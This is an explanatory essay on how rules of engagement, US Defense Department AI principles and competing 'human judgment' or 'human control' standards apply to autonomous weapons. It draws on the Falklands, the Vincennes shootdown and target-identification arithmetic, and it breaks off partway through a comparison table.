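# Rules of Engagement for Autonomous Weapons and the Responsible, Traceable and Governable Use of Military AI

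## Rules of engagement, autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's five AI principles

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority, such as a government or headquarters, that permit, limit or forbid the use of force and of certain capabilities in an operation. They specify when, where, against whom and on whose authority a force may fire. States wrote them for people who see a target and decide whether to attack it. An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a commander must decide in advance much of what ROE used to leave until the moment of firing. In February 2020 the United States Department of Defense adopted five principles for its use of artificial intelligence (AI). Three of them, which call for AI to be responsible, traceable and governable, relate to how a force gives, records and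 withdraws permission to attack.

A British signal from the Falklands War is a short example of such an order. In late April 1982, after Argentina had seized the islands, the Ministry of Defence amended the rules for its nuclear-powered submarines. The new wording, preserved in the ministry's *Falklands* papers, allowed a crew that detected a submarine "not classified nuclear" to presume it was Argentine and attack it.

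This is a rule of engagement because it came from an authority above the force and gave permission without assigning a task. A captain who met such a submarine could attack it, but the rule did not order him to look for one. It also set how certain he had to be before attacking. Argentina's submarines ran on diesel engines and batteries, and the British submarines then in the South Atlantic were nuclear-powered, so he could rely on a sonar classification of the propulsion instead of proof of nationality. Positive identification is the military term for the degree of certainty that ROE require before anyone may attack an object or person as a lawful target. A third country's diesel submarine would have met the same test, and the ministry presumably accepted that risk.

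The rule resembles a target profile, the set of sensor features an autonomous weapon uses to identify a target. "Submarine, not nuclear" would work as a crude profile. In 1982, though, an officer applied the test, and he could hold his fire if something else about the contact troubled him.

### Who issues the rules

States seldom publish their ROE. A Canadian brigadier-general told a parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that NATO members do not usually disclose them, chiefly because an enemy could infer the force's tactics from them. Past wars are therefore the best source on how ROE are made. The Falklands War record is unusually detailed on the change that allowed a British submarine to sink the cruiser *General Belgrano*.

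On 30 April 1982 Britain established a total exclusion zone reaching 200 nautical miles around the Falkland Islands. The Argentine cruiser *Belgrano* was outside it. Early on 2 May Admiral Woodward, who led the British ships at sea, asked for a rule change to allow an attack on the cruiser there, according to Margaret Thatcher in Hansard (1984). He could not authorise the change himself. No.10's *Falklands* record of the meeting that widened the rules lists Thatcher, four ministerial colleagues including the Attorney General, two admirals and a senior diplomat. The new rule permitted attacks on Argentine warships outside the zone, within geographical limits that the government was still keeping secret when asked about them in Hansard (1985).

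The captain of HMS *Conqueror*, the submarine trailing the cruiser, had never asked for the change, as a defence minister confirmed in Hansard (1984). He already had orders to attack as soon as the ROE allowed it, according to his attack report, reproduced in a history on the Comms Museum's site. He therefore received the order to attack separately from the permission to carry it out. His crew began to receive the broadcast containing the new rule at 14:00 and should have had a clean copy within a few minutes, but rough seas had damaged the wireless mast and they did not get one until about 16:00. Until then he still had to follow the older, narrower rule. He fired three torpedoes shortly before 19:00.

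Thatcher wrote that the changes to the rules took account of "diplomatic, military and legal considerations". Her letters are the government's own defence of a decision that critics attacked for years, so they are weak evidence on whether the cruiser posed the threat she described, but better evidence on how ROE are made. *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) describes much the same mixture as general practice. Four serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote it for the International Institute of Humanitarian Law. In their account, the law sets the outer limit on what ROE can permit. Policy may restrict force further, for instance when a government caps incidental civilian harm below the level the law would tolerate, but it can never authorise what the law forbids. The military considerations are the needs of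 the mission and the threat from the enemy.

National authorities approve rules of engagement (ROE), or the governing body of an international organisation such as the UN or NATO approves them with its members' agreement. Lower-level commanders may tighten the rules they receive but may not exceed them. Some states treat ROE as guidance, while others treat them as lawful commands. Individuals and units normally keep the right to defend themselves regardless of the mission's ROE, but some states let commanders limit that right, and others keep self-defence out of ROE altogether.

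Accounts also differ on who drafts ROE. Cole and colleagues assign the drafting to operations or plans staff, with the lawyer as principal assistant. Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes ROE as usually the work of military legal advisers. The American *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference book for military lawyers, calls ROE "the commanders' tools for regulating the use of force". The United States also has standing rules for all its troops, and the version in force in 2020 dated from 13 June 2005.

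### What the law adds, and what other orders do

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, binds a force whether or not its commander repeats it. Unlike IHL, ROE can change in an afternoon, as they did on 2 May 1982. Even so, much of the language of ROE reflects a few IHL rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only against the former. Proportionality forbids an attack that may cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require a force to take constant care during its operations to spare civilians and civilian objects.

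The law also applies to a weapon before any operation begins. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to examine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it conducts legal reviews under its own directives, checking, for example, whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate or calculated to cause unnecessary suffering.

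A weapon becomes available once it passes that review, but ROE and several kinds of order, which Vestner distinguishes in the Lieber Institute article, determine whether a unit may use it at a particular time and place. Targeting directives specify in more detail what a force may strike and how it must limit collateral damage. A tactical directive regulates one kind of mission or one weapon system, for the whole force or for certain units. Soldiers usually do not see these documents in full. They carry a card with a simplified version of the rules that concern them.

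The divisions are less clear in practice. ROE may appear inside an operation order or as a separate message, and Cole and colleagues warn staffs to keep the passages on force consistent throughout a plan. But they maintain that ROE neither assign missions nor give tactical instructions. *Conqueror*'s orders were consistent with this boundary. It is harder to maintain with an autonomous weapon, because the person who enters a search area and a target type is choosing a tactic and setting the limits of permitted force at the same time.

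### Ordering from a menu

The San Remo Handbook provides a standard form for exchanges like the one of 2 May 1982. Its annex sorts model rules into numbered series: 10 to 13 for self-defence, 30 for attacks on military objectives, 31 for the identification of targets, 57 for zones, and 141 for the destruction of satellites. The measures are prohibitions, restrictions and permissions. Many deliberately contradict one another because Cole and colleagues expected each state to pick those that its own law and policy allow. Where the word SPECIFY appears in a measure, the drafter has to insert a range, a weapon type, a nationality or a kind of conduct. British ministers set such a range in 1982, when they agreed that the force could shoot down Argentine aircraft within 40 miles of it, according to the catalogue entry for the Cabinet Office (1982) minutes.

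A commander who finds the existing rules too narrow or too loose sends a request listing the measures wanted (ROEREQ in the Handbook's shorthand). The higher authority replies with an authorisation (ROEAUTH), and an implementation message (ROEIMP) then puts the measures into effect for the force.

Messages of this kind appear in the Falklands archives long before anyone wrote the Handbook. In one signal in the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands* papers, the task force commander asks for rules that would let submarines attack the Argentine aircraft carrier if its aircraft struck the British ships. Another signal in the same papers gives permission to attack the carrier at the earliest possible moment, unless it was beyond a defined line or inside territorial limits. If the second signal answers the first, which is not certain, London granted more than the commander had asked for.

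An authority can also grant a rule but require a commander at a named level to approve its use beforehand, either case by case or for a set period, area or mission. The Handbook calls such a rule "retained". This is how ROE allocate engagement authority, the power to order or approve an attack. Under the Handbook, if the ROE do not address a measure, a commander must assume that no authority exists to take it, beyond the defence of self and unit.

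NATO's Military Committee issued the alliance's own rules of engagement document, MC 362/1, in 2003. It too lists measures from which a commander requests those an operation requires, and a higher authority grants them. The Lieber Institute article names both MC 362/1 and the San Remo Handbook as templates that states and coalitions use to draft their rules.

The Handbook, which dates from 2009, has no series for autonomous weapons. A drafter who needed one could use the Handbook's spare numbers or fit the weapon under an existing heading, such as air-to-surface munitions. The second option would settle whether the weapon may be flown, but not who chooses its targets. The most similar weapons in the Handbook are probably land mines, booby traps and naval mines, since they also do their harm after the person responsible has left.

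Vestner thinks ROE suit military AI well. They already combine law, policy and military need, they can differ for each system and mission, and a commander with the right authority can change them as events unfold. He suggests using them to set the zone in which operators may use a system, or the kind of control they must keep over it. His case is reasonable, but he argues from the design of ROE rather than from any operation in which a force tried this. His proposal would also give ROE the kind of tactical detail that the Handbook tells drafters to leave out.

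### Autonomous, supervised, semi-autonomous

How much rules of engagement must settle in advance depends on which decisions people still make when the weapon is used. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) provides the working US definitions of autonomous weapons.

An autonomous weapon system can, after activation, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A long-standing example is the Israeli Harpy, a small drone with a warhead that flies over an area, searches for radar emissions and dives onto the source. The crew that launches it does not choose the specific radar it attacks. Vestner's Lieber Institute article mentions two less certain examples: the American LRASM anti-ship missile, which can "reportedly" select targets by itself, and the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which "allegedly" pursued and attacked people in Libya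 in March 2020 without an operator's direct control. Vestner's qualifiers are appropriate because an outsider can rarely tell from a strike whether the software selected the target.

Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are designed to let a supervising operator intervene and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. One example is the Phalanx gun, which many warships carry against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it searches for, tracks and fires at targets by itself, and the crew can halt it.

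A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may track them, time its shot or home in on its own. The Exocet missile of the Falklands War seems to fit this category. A ship's crew chose a target and fired, the missile flew just above the waves on inertial guidance, and near the end its own radar found the ship and guided the missile into it. The directive counts such fire-and-forget weapons as semi-autonomous when crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it activates, detects only the targets they selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile. An Exocet fired along a bearing in the hope of hitting something would be hard to fit under the definition.

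Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. An officer who sends a weapon against the column on the northern road is using it semi-autonomously. If the officer sends the same weapon to destroy any tank of that model within 20 kilometres, the weapon selects the targets and is operating autonomously. "Not classified nuclear" also describes a class of submarine rather than a specific group, so a machine acting on the signal of April 1982 would have been an autonomous weapon.

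Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets and leave the decision to attack to a person. Israel's AI systems Lavender and Gospel are the usual examples. Such systems fall outside Directive 3000.09 because they are not weapons, but the ROE still govern any attack based on their output. The directive also excludes mines.

### Five principles, in two versions

Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement. Any AI in the weapons must also be consistent with the five ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI in the modern sense, and the principles also cover AI unrelated to weapons.

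The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the department, first drafted the principles. Over 15 months, the board held two public listening sessions and three expert roundtables, tested its draft in a classified red-team session and a table-top exercise, and received almost 200 pages of public comment. It sent its recommendations to the Secretary in October 2019, and its *AI Principles* contains the proposed wording. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, contains the final wording, which the 2023 directive repeats almost word for word. The two versions are closely paraphrased below.

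| Principle | Proposal of October 2019 | Adopted text of February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Human beings should exercise appropriate levels of judgment and stay responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems. | Department personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care, and stay responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. |
| Equitable | The department should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias, in combat or other systems, that would inadvertently harm people. | The department will take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. |
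| Traceable | Technical experts should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. | Relevant personnel will have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. |
| Reliable | Systems should have a well-defined domain of use, and testing should assure their safety, security and robustness within it throughout their life. | AI will have well-defined uses, and testing will cover its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life. |
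| Governable | Systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and should allow human or automated shutdown if they show unintended escalatory or other behaviour. | The department will design AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and will be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. |

"Should" became "will" throughout, which makes the adopted text firmer, but it is also narrower in places. The most important deletion is the word "outcomes". The board's version would have made people responsible for what an AI system brought about, as well as for developing, deploying and using it. The announcement gives no reason for the deletion. A defender could point out that the law of war judges commanders on good faith and on the information they had at the time, so responsibility for every outcome would go beyond the law. That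 seems a fair point, but the adopted wording could still allow a commander to accept responsibility for switching a weapon on and deny responsibility for what it then struck.

The Department of Defense's traceability principle, by contrast, could cover more people than the board's. The board asked for understanding only among technical experts, while the department's phrase "relevant personnel" can include commanders and operators, though the department does not define who is relevant. In the governability principle, the department dropped the words "human or automated", which removed the board's explicit mention of a system that shuts itself down. This matters most in a link loss, when jamming, distance or a fault cuts the weapon off from its operator and no human command can reach it.

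Of the five principles, responsibility, traceability and governability translate most directly into orders about an attack, but the adopted text of each lacks the detail such orders need. The responsibility principle does not specify which level of command must approve a strike, and states and scholars dispute the meaning of "appropriate levels of judgment". The traceability principle covers understanding the technology and documenting its design, but does not mention keeping an engagement record, the stored data and orders from which investigators could reconstruct a particular attack. A weapon may be governable in the sense that it has an off switch even if nobody has orders about when to use it. ROE are the natural place to supply much of this detail, through new clauses if the existing menus do not cover it.

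Design and testing mostly determine a weapon's reliability and equity, and a commander in the field can do little to improve either. But both limit what the commander may properly permit. If engineers tested a weapon against armoured vehicles in open desert, its reliability is known only for that use, and the operating limits in the ROE (the area, time, target types, number of engagements and conditions within which a force may use it) should stay within the tested ones. If a recognition system mistakes one region's farm trucks for military vehicles more often than another's, its use may be indefensible in the first region even if it is acceptable in the second, and the rule on where a force may use the weapon should reflect that difference.

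## What rules of engagement ask of the person who fires

The Falklands rule of April 1982 required a submarine captain to make one classification, nuclear or not, which his sonar operators could settle by listening. Most ROE require more of the person who fires. A soldier may have to judge what an approaching stranger intends, or whether a man on the ground has stopped fighting. Marcin Marcinko, a lawyer at the Jagiellonian University, observes in an abstract for the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023) that ROE read as categorical orders but often leave the response to a commander's or soldier's knowledge, experience and intuition. An autonomous weapon has only sensor readings and the tests people set for them, so somebody has to turn each judgement into a measurement or make the judgement before launch.

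### Hostile act and hostile intent

A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against a unit or the people it protects. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Under the American standing rules of 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in part, a unit commander always has the right and obligation to defend the unit against either. Cole and colleagues note that some other countries apply these terms only to the rules for accomplishing a mission, not to self-defence.

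Sensors can detect many hostile acts. An anti-ship missile flies fast and low toward the ship, and hardly anything civilian behaves that way, so crews can leave a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Hostile acts are harder to distinguish on land, where a rifle fired at a patrol produces much the same flash and sound as one fired in the air at a wedding.

Intent is harder because it is not a physical quantity. A machine would have to infer it from range, closing speed, heading, radar emissions or a failure to stop after a warning. Soldiers rely on similar cues and have a poor record of reading them. According to the Global Public Policy Institute's study of hostile intent (GPPi, 2017), troops in Afghanistan killed civilians whose behaviour they took as a sign of an imminent threat. These civilians had come too close to checkpoints or convoys, run away when international forces approached, or tended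 irrigation ditches and crops.

All of that behaviour is easy to measure. Tracking software could log a car within 50 metres of a convoy or a figure digging beside a road, probably more consistently than a tired soldier. It would miss that the driver's brakes had failed, or that the figure was a farmer taking his turn for the water. The soldier may not know this either, but he can shout, wait, ask an interpreter or remember seeing the same farmer the day before. ROE often provide for such steps, and the San Remo Handbook has separate series for warnings and warning shots. A machine can broadcast a warning too, but the response is hard to interpret, since a driver who keeps coming may not have understood the warning.

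*Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) makes a serious argument on the other side, pointing out that panic, vengeance and the limits of human senses worsen soldiers' firing decisions, and that much of the law of war exists to contain those emotions. Soldiers' fear for their own lives presumably explains some of the Afghan shootings, and a machine would not have that fear. But this helps only if the people who set the machine's threshold for firing demand stronger evidence than frightened soldiers did. If they copy the soldiers' threshold, the machine will repeat the soldiers' mistakes faster.

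Once the proper authority has declared an enemy force hostile, American troops may attack its members without first observing a hostile act or hostile intent. Most offensive uses of autonomous weapons would probably rest on such a declaration, and would then depend on whether the weapon can identify members of that force.

### Positive identification

Before operators attack an approved target, NATO doctrine requires them to establish, by eye, electronic means or otherwise, that the object in front of them is the one headquarters validated. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) places this check at the end of a long process, in which staff have already considered whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the ROE. The check therefore only establishes whether the object is the same one. A weapon searching for anything that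 fits a target profile instead detects whether an object belongs to a class, and nobody has validated that particular object beforehand. NATO does attack unanticipated targets through a faster procedure, but its staff still apply the selection criteria to the individual target, less formally and under more time pressure.

The weapon measures shape, heat, speed, sound or radar signature. These measurements work well for identifying objects that are military by nature. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a target profile for an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. A profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over is much more dangerous, because civilians may be fleeing in similar trucks. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry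 troops to the front is a military objective only while the army uses it that way, but the sensor readings may be identical an hour later when a family is inside.

Even a good classifier can fail badly when targets are rare. In a hypothetical example, a weapon searches an area containing 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military and 980 are civilian. Its classifier detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. It therefore flags 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so only about 49% of the vehicles it flags are military.

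The general formula is as follows, where *p* is the military share of the traffic, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

share of flags that are right = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

| Vehicles in the area | False-alarm rate | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 military, 980 civilian | 2% | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
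| 20 military, 980 civilian | 0.1% | 19 | about 1 | 95% |
| 200 military, 800 civilian | 2% | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 5 military, 980 civilian | 2% | about 5 | about 20 | 20% |

The last row shows what happens if other units destroy 15 of the original 20 military vehicles. The classifier has not changed, but four out of five of its flags are now wrong. A weapon that a commander approved in the morning on sound figures could therefore be unacceptable by the afternoon, because so few military vehicles are left.

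This is why an accuracy figure cannot satisfy an identification rule by itself. In the first row, the classifier is right about 97.9% of vehicles overall, but one that never flagged anything would score 98%. Overall accuracy mostly reflects how many civilian vehicles the machine left alone, while the rule concerns the few it would attack. The figure also gives a misidentified bus the same weight as a misidentified empty lorry. The law of war also sets no minimum accuracy. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Under Additional Protocol I, they must presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is civilian. A person still has to decide which of the classifier's scores count as doubt.

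Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would solve much of the problem, but one strike in 20 would still hit a civilian vehicle, and the rate would be hard to prove. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would have to run about 3,000 civilian vehicles past the sensor without a single false alarm, and the claim would hold only for similar vehicles in similar conditions. The *Operational Law Handbook* says American military lawyers should know the capabilities and constraints of the weapons their commanders use. For this weapon, they would need the false-alarm rate where it is used and an estimate of the local traffic.

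The same arithmetic applies to a human lookout, who also makes more mistakes when targets are rare. A lookout can seek a different kind of evidence, and so can a weapon with a second sensor. If a second classifier with the original error rates had to agree before each attack, the two together would flag about 18 military vehicles and fewer than one civilian vehicle, so about 98% of flags would be right. These figures hold only if the classifiers' errors are independent, which they won't be if both sensors respond to a truck's outline and so misidentify the same trucks.

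One clear advantage of automation is that it can shorten the time between identifying a target and attacking it. Anderson and colleagues argue that this leaves less time for the target to move or for civilians to approach. They cite Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit mobile vehicles accurately in a city. NATO asked for armed drones, but people flew those remotely, so the episode is evidence for the value of speed and endurance rather than of letting a weapon select its own targets. A shorter gap also doesn't prevent an attack on a vehicle that the weapon has misidentified.

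### Surrender and incapacity

The law forbids attacks on anyone who is surrendering, or who can no longer fight because of wounds or sickness. A soldier can have the right to shoot a man and lose it a second later. To follow the same rule, a machine would have to detect posture, raised arms, a dropped object or a lack of movement.

These measurements can make a harmless person look like a threat, or a threat look harmless. According to the ICRC, a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands could look, when reduced to sensor inputs, like one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. A wounded man may lie still, as a sniper does, or he may gesture incoherently in pain or crawl toward the enemy line for medical care. Designers cannot simply program in an agreed signal of surrender, because there is none. Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat a white flag as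 surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

In 1991, Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, surrendered to a drone from the battleship USS *Wisconsin* by waving white cloth at it. The surrender worked because sailors were watching the drone's video and understood the gesture.

The ICRC concludes that it is hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations, and it wants a treaty to ban that use. It adds that using a large swarm unable to recognise surrender might amount to denial of quarter, the crime of fighting so that nobody survives. Such weapons are partly comparable to artillery, since a crew firing over the horizon cannot see people surrendering either. Anderson and colleagues list artillery and long-range missiles among weapons that nobody regards as inherently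 illegal, so the only question is whether they are used lawfully. But an artillery commander chooses the place and time of a strike using recent information about who is there, while a commander who releases a searching weapon may not know where or when it will strike.

Restricting the weapon to tanks and other military equipment removes most of this problem, but a tank whose crew has climbed out with their hands up still matches the target profile.

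### Self-defence without a self

Cole and colleagues describe self-defence as the use of force against an attack or imminent attack, and they distinguish between defence of the individual, the unit, other people and the nation. In *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021), J. F. R. Boddens Hosang, a senior lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, notes that most legal systems treat self-defence as an inherent right, or at least as a personal decision by whoever invokes it. An uncrewed boat has no life to save and cannot make a personal decision.

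This does not matter when a machine protects people. A Phalanx gun defends sailors, and their captain exercises the unit's right of self-defence by switching it on. The difficulty arises when an uncrewed craft is alone. In August 2022 an Iranian vessel took an unarmed American sail drone in tow in the Gulf. According to the US Navy, a patrol ship and a helicopter responded, and the Iranians let the drone go. Nobody fired. An armed drone with software to protect itself would have detected a ship approaching, stopping alongside and attaching a line. Those readings could indicate an attack, a theft, or a fisherman salvaging what he takes for wreckage.

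Force in such a case could rest on three legal grounds. The first treats the boat as part of a unit. The American standing rules extend unit self-defence to other US forces in the vicinity, though whether an empty boat counts as "forces" is debatable, and there may be nobody else nearby. The second treats the boat as property, for which the San Remo Handbook has its own series of rules. Some national laws restrict deadly force in defence of property, however, so two allies could operate identical boats under opposite permissions. The third sets aside self-defence and relies on what the state has authorised. Corn's *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense* criticises how the American rules construct national, unit and individual self-defence, and its subtitle proposes recalibrating them around a public authority to use force.

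Treating the boat as property seems the most natural reading in peacetime, when a mistaken shot could start a war. In an armed conflict, how the boat is classified matters much less, because mission rules will often allow it to attack enemy warships whether or not they threaten it.

An uncrewed craft can also wait longer before firing. Anderson and colleagues note that keeping personnel away from enemy fire reduces the pressure on them to answer threats with greater force. A captain with 300 sailors aboard may have good reason to fire at an ambiguous contact before it comes into range. That reason is much weaker for an empty boat, so its rules could reasonably withhold permission to act on hostile intent alone.

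### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. People decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous attack, but it matters here because the ship's sensors recorded the essential facts correctly.

The rules encouraged early action. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Navy afterwards stressed to its captains in the Gulf that they need not wait to be shot at before firing. On the morning of 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. Intelligence had warned of Iranian F-14 fighters there.

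The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that combined radar tracks and displayed them to the crew. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. Men in the ship's combat information centre told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending and accelerating toward the ship. One operator reported a military code, perhaps because his equipment had picked up another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The ship broadcast warnings and heard no answer. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft was a possible threat. The investigators thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data to fit an expected attack may have played a major part, and they recommended no disciplinary action against Rogers.

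A program reading the altitude would not have confused a climb with a descent, but that does not show that software should have made the decision. The aircraft had come from an airfield with fighters on it, was approaching the ship, and had not answered. A program that gave those cues enough weight would also have fired. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat, so the data did not determine the decision.

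Aegis also contributed to the mistake. Its large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from small numerical displays that did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some later analysts also suspect a mix-up over track numbers. The system had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so a sailor who entered the old number would have read out correct data about the wrong aircraft. An identification rule can therefore fail even when every measurement is accurate. A person who approves a machine's targets under similar pressure cannot be counted on to catch its errors.

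### Do autonomous weapons need rules of their own?

If the ordinary tests depend so heavily on a person at the scene, one might expect agreement that autonomous weapons need separate ROE. There is none. The case against separate rules goes roughly like this:

1. ROE are orders, and only people can obey or disobey an order.
2. A person always decides to activate the weapon.
3. The limits on whom and what a force may attack are the same whatever weapon it uses.
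4. So existing ROE already bind the person who activates an autonomous weapon. If the weapon cannot meet the identification rule, that person may not use it.

The first two claims are strong. Directive 3000.09 places the duty to follow ROE on people, and the ICRC, which is critical of these weapons, insists that a human always makes the decision to launch one. The third is right about the law, although ROE have always taken some account of the weapon. Boddens Hosang mentions directives that forbid long-range artillery to fire unless someone can observe the target, a restriction that may go beyond what the law requires. The conclusion also has practical appeal, because a separate rulebook for machines could easily become looser and let them attack on evidence that would not satisfy a soldier's rules.

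The case for separate rules starts from the moment of decision:

1. Tests such as hostile intent and positive identification apply to a particular target at about the time of firing.
2. With an autonomous weapon, no person assesses that target at that time.
3. The human decision therefore moves back to activation, and concerns a class of targets over an area and a period.
4. Ordinary ROE do not tell a commander how to make that earlier decision.
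5. So a force needs rules written for it.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the decision to attack users make when they activate the weapon. The ICRC holds that an attack begins at activation, and that the user must by then have assessed every strike the weapon might make. Sari replies that nobody can fully meet the duty to verify a target by then, because the duty applies to the actual person or object, which the weapon has not yet found. Part of the verification therefore falls to the machine after launch. His argument seems the better one on verification, because a commander can establish beforehand that tanks of a certain type are lawful targets, but not that the object the sensor later finds will be such a tank. It also increases the need for new rules, because an order that regulated only activation would leave out the check that determines what the weapon hits.

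The weakest claim in this argument is that ordinary ROE don't cover the earlier decision. The San Remo Handbook has rules for mines and for unobserved indirect fire, and a drafter could adapt both. Boddens Hosang roughly agrees. He thinks the classic system can work but may eventually have to move from rules for operators toward rules for particular weapons. *Navigating the Minefield* (2025), a paper by a US Army War College fellow, also recommends adapting existing ROE.

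Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the word "separate", which covers two proposals. Marcinko asks whether future weapons that could change their own rules of operation would need ROE separate from those of the human force around them, and whether such machines could handle ROE at all. He leaves both questions open. In his Lieber Institute article, Vestner wants rules for the people who use the machine. These could specify when an operator must report unexpected events to a superior, when a commander must seek legal advice, and whether an algorithm that has developed new features needs another legal review.

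Vestner's proposal is more persuasive for existing weapons. It is compatible with the view that ROE bind only people, since people would still be the ones under orders. Rules written for a machine would in practice be software requirements, and a commander cannot discipline software for breaking them.

How urgent this is depends on whether a force's existing rules allow what they don't mention. Under the San Remo Handbook, a commander has no authority to do something the rules don't mention, except in self-defence. The American standing rules, by contrast, are permissive by design, and a commander may use any lawful weapon available for the mission unless a rule restricts it or reserves its approval to a higher level. Once the Pentagon has fielded an autonomous weapon, an American commander could therefore take the absence of ROE about it as permission to use it.

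## Human judgment over the use of force

Even when the ROE do not mention autonomous weapons, an American commander still has one general requirement to meet. Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other states, and campaigners for a treaty, ask for "meaningful human control". Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement". These similar phrases can lead to different orders for the same attack.

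### Three formulas

The glossary of the Department of Defense's directive defines "failure", "fielding" and "target selection", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". American officials left the phrase open on purpose. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the UN talks in Geneva, describes the key issue as making machines carry out what commanders and operators intend, and calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still quotes that explanation to members of Congress. According to the primer, a person must assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

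Human Rights Watch (2023) criticizes the department for not clearing up the ambiguity when it revised the directive. The criticism is fair, but a single standard would be hard to write because a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate as a brigade staff can before a two-hour search for tanks.

A more serious weakness is that the sentence concerns design, so a weapon can comply if it allows operators to exercise judgment, even if they never do. Other provisions partly address this. Users must act with appropriate care and obey the ROE, the services must certify that operators have had suitable training, and the responsibility principle requires personnel to actually exercise judgment, at least where AI is involved. But a commander who has met all these requirements still has no way to tell whether the judgment was good enough.

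"Meaningful human control" puts more weight on what a person can do to the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2018) explains that states add words such as "meaningful" or "effective" to stress that the control should not be illusory. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of NGOs, wants people to have such control when a weapon identifies targets, selects them and applies force. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), by Article 36, a British NGO in the coalition, proposed that states check for such control in their weapons reviews. These positions do not amount to an agreed definition, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who support the idea, call the phrase a placeholder. They want control to make someone accountable and to keep decisions over life with a moral agent, and they think states still have to settle which decisions belong exclusively to people.

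*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence's policy on military AI, requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry says this could mean real-time supervision, or control through the parameters people set for the system. If setting parameters can be enough, the British position is close to the American one, though the ministry may yet revise its wording.

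A hypothetical attack shows where the formulas differ. A brigade wants to destroy enemy self-propelled howitzers hidden in a 10-by-10-kilometre area. It has munitions that can circle for two hours, recognise that model of howitzer and dive on it. The staff believe the villages in the area are empty. In this example, the munitions have passed their legal review, and IHL permits the attack except where the table lists a doubt.

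| How the brigade attacks | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Meaningful human control, in the campaign's wording | Context-appropriate human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator sees each howitzer on video and orders each dive. | Allowed | Allowed, if the operator has a real chance to refuse | Allowed |
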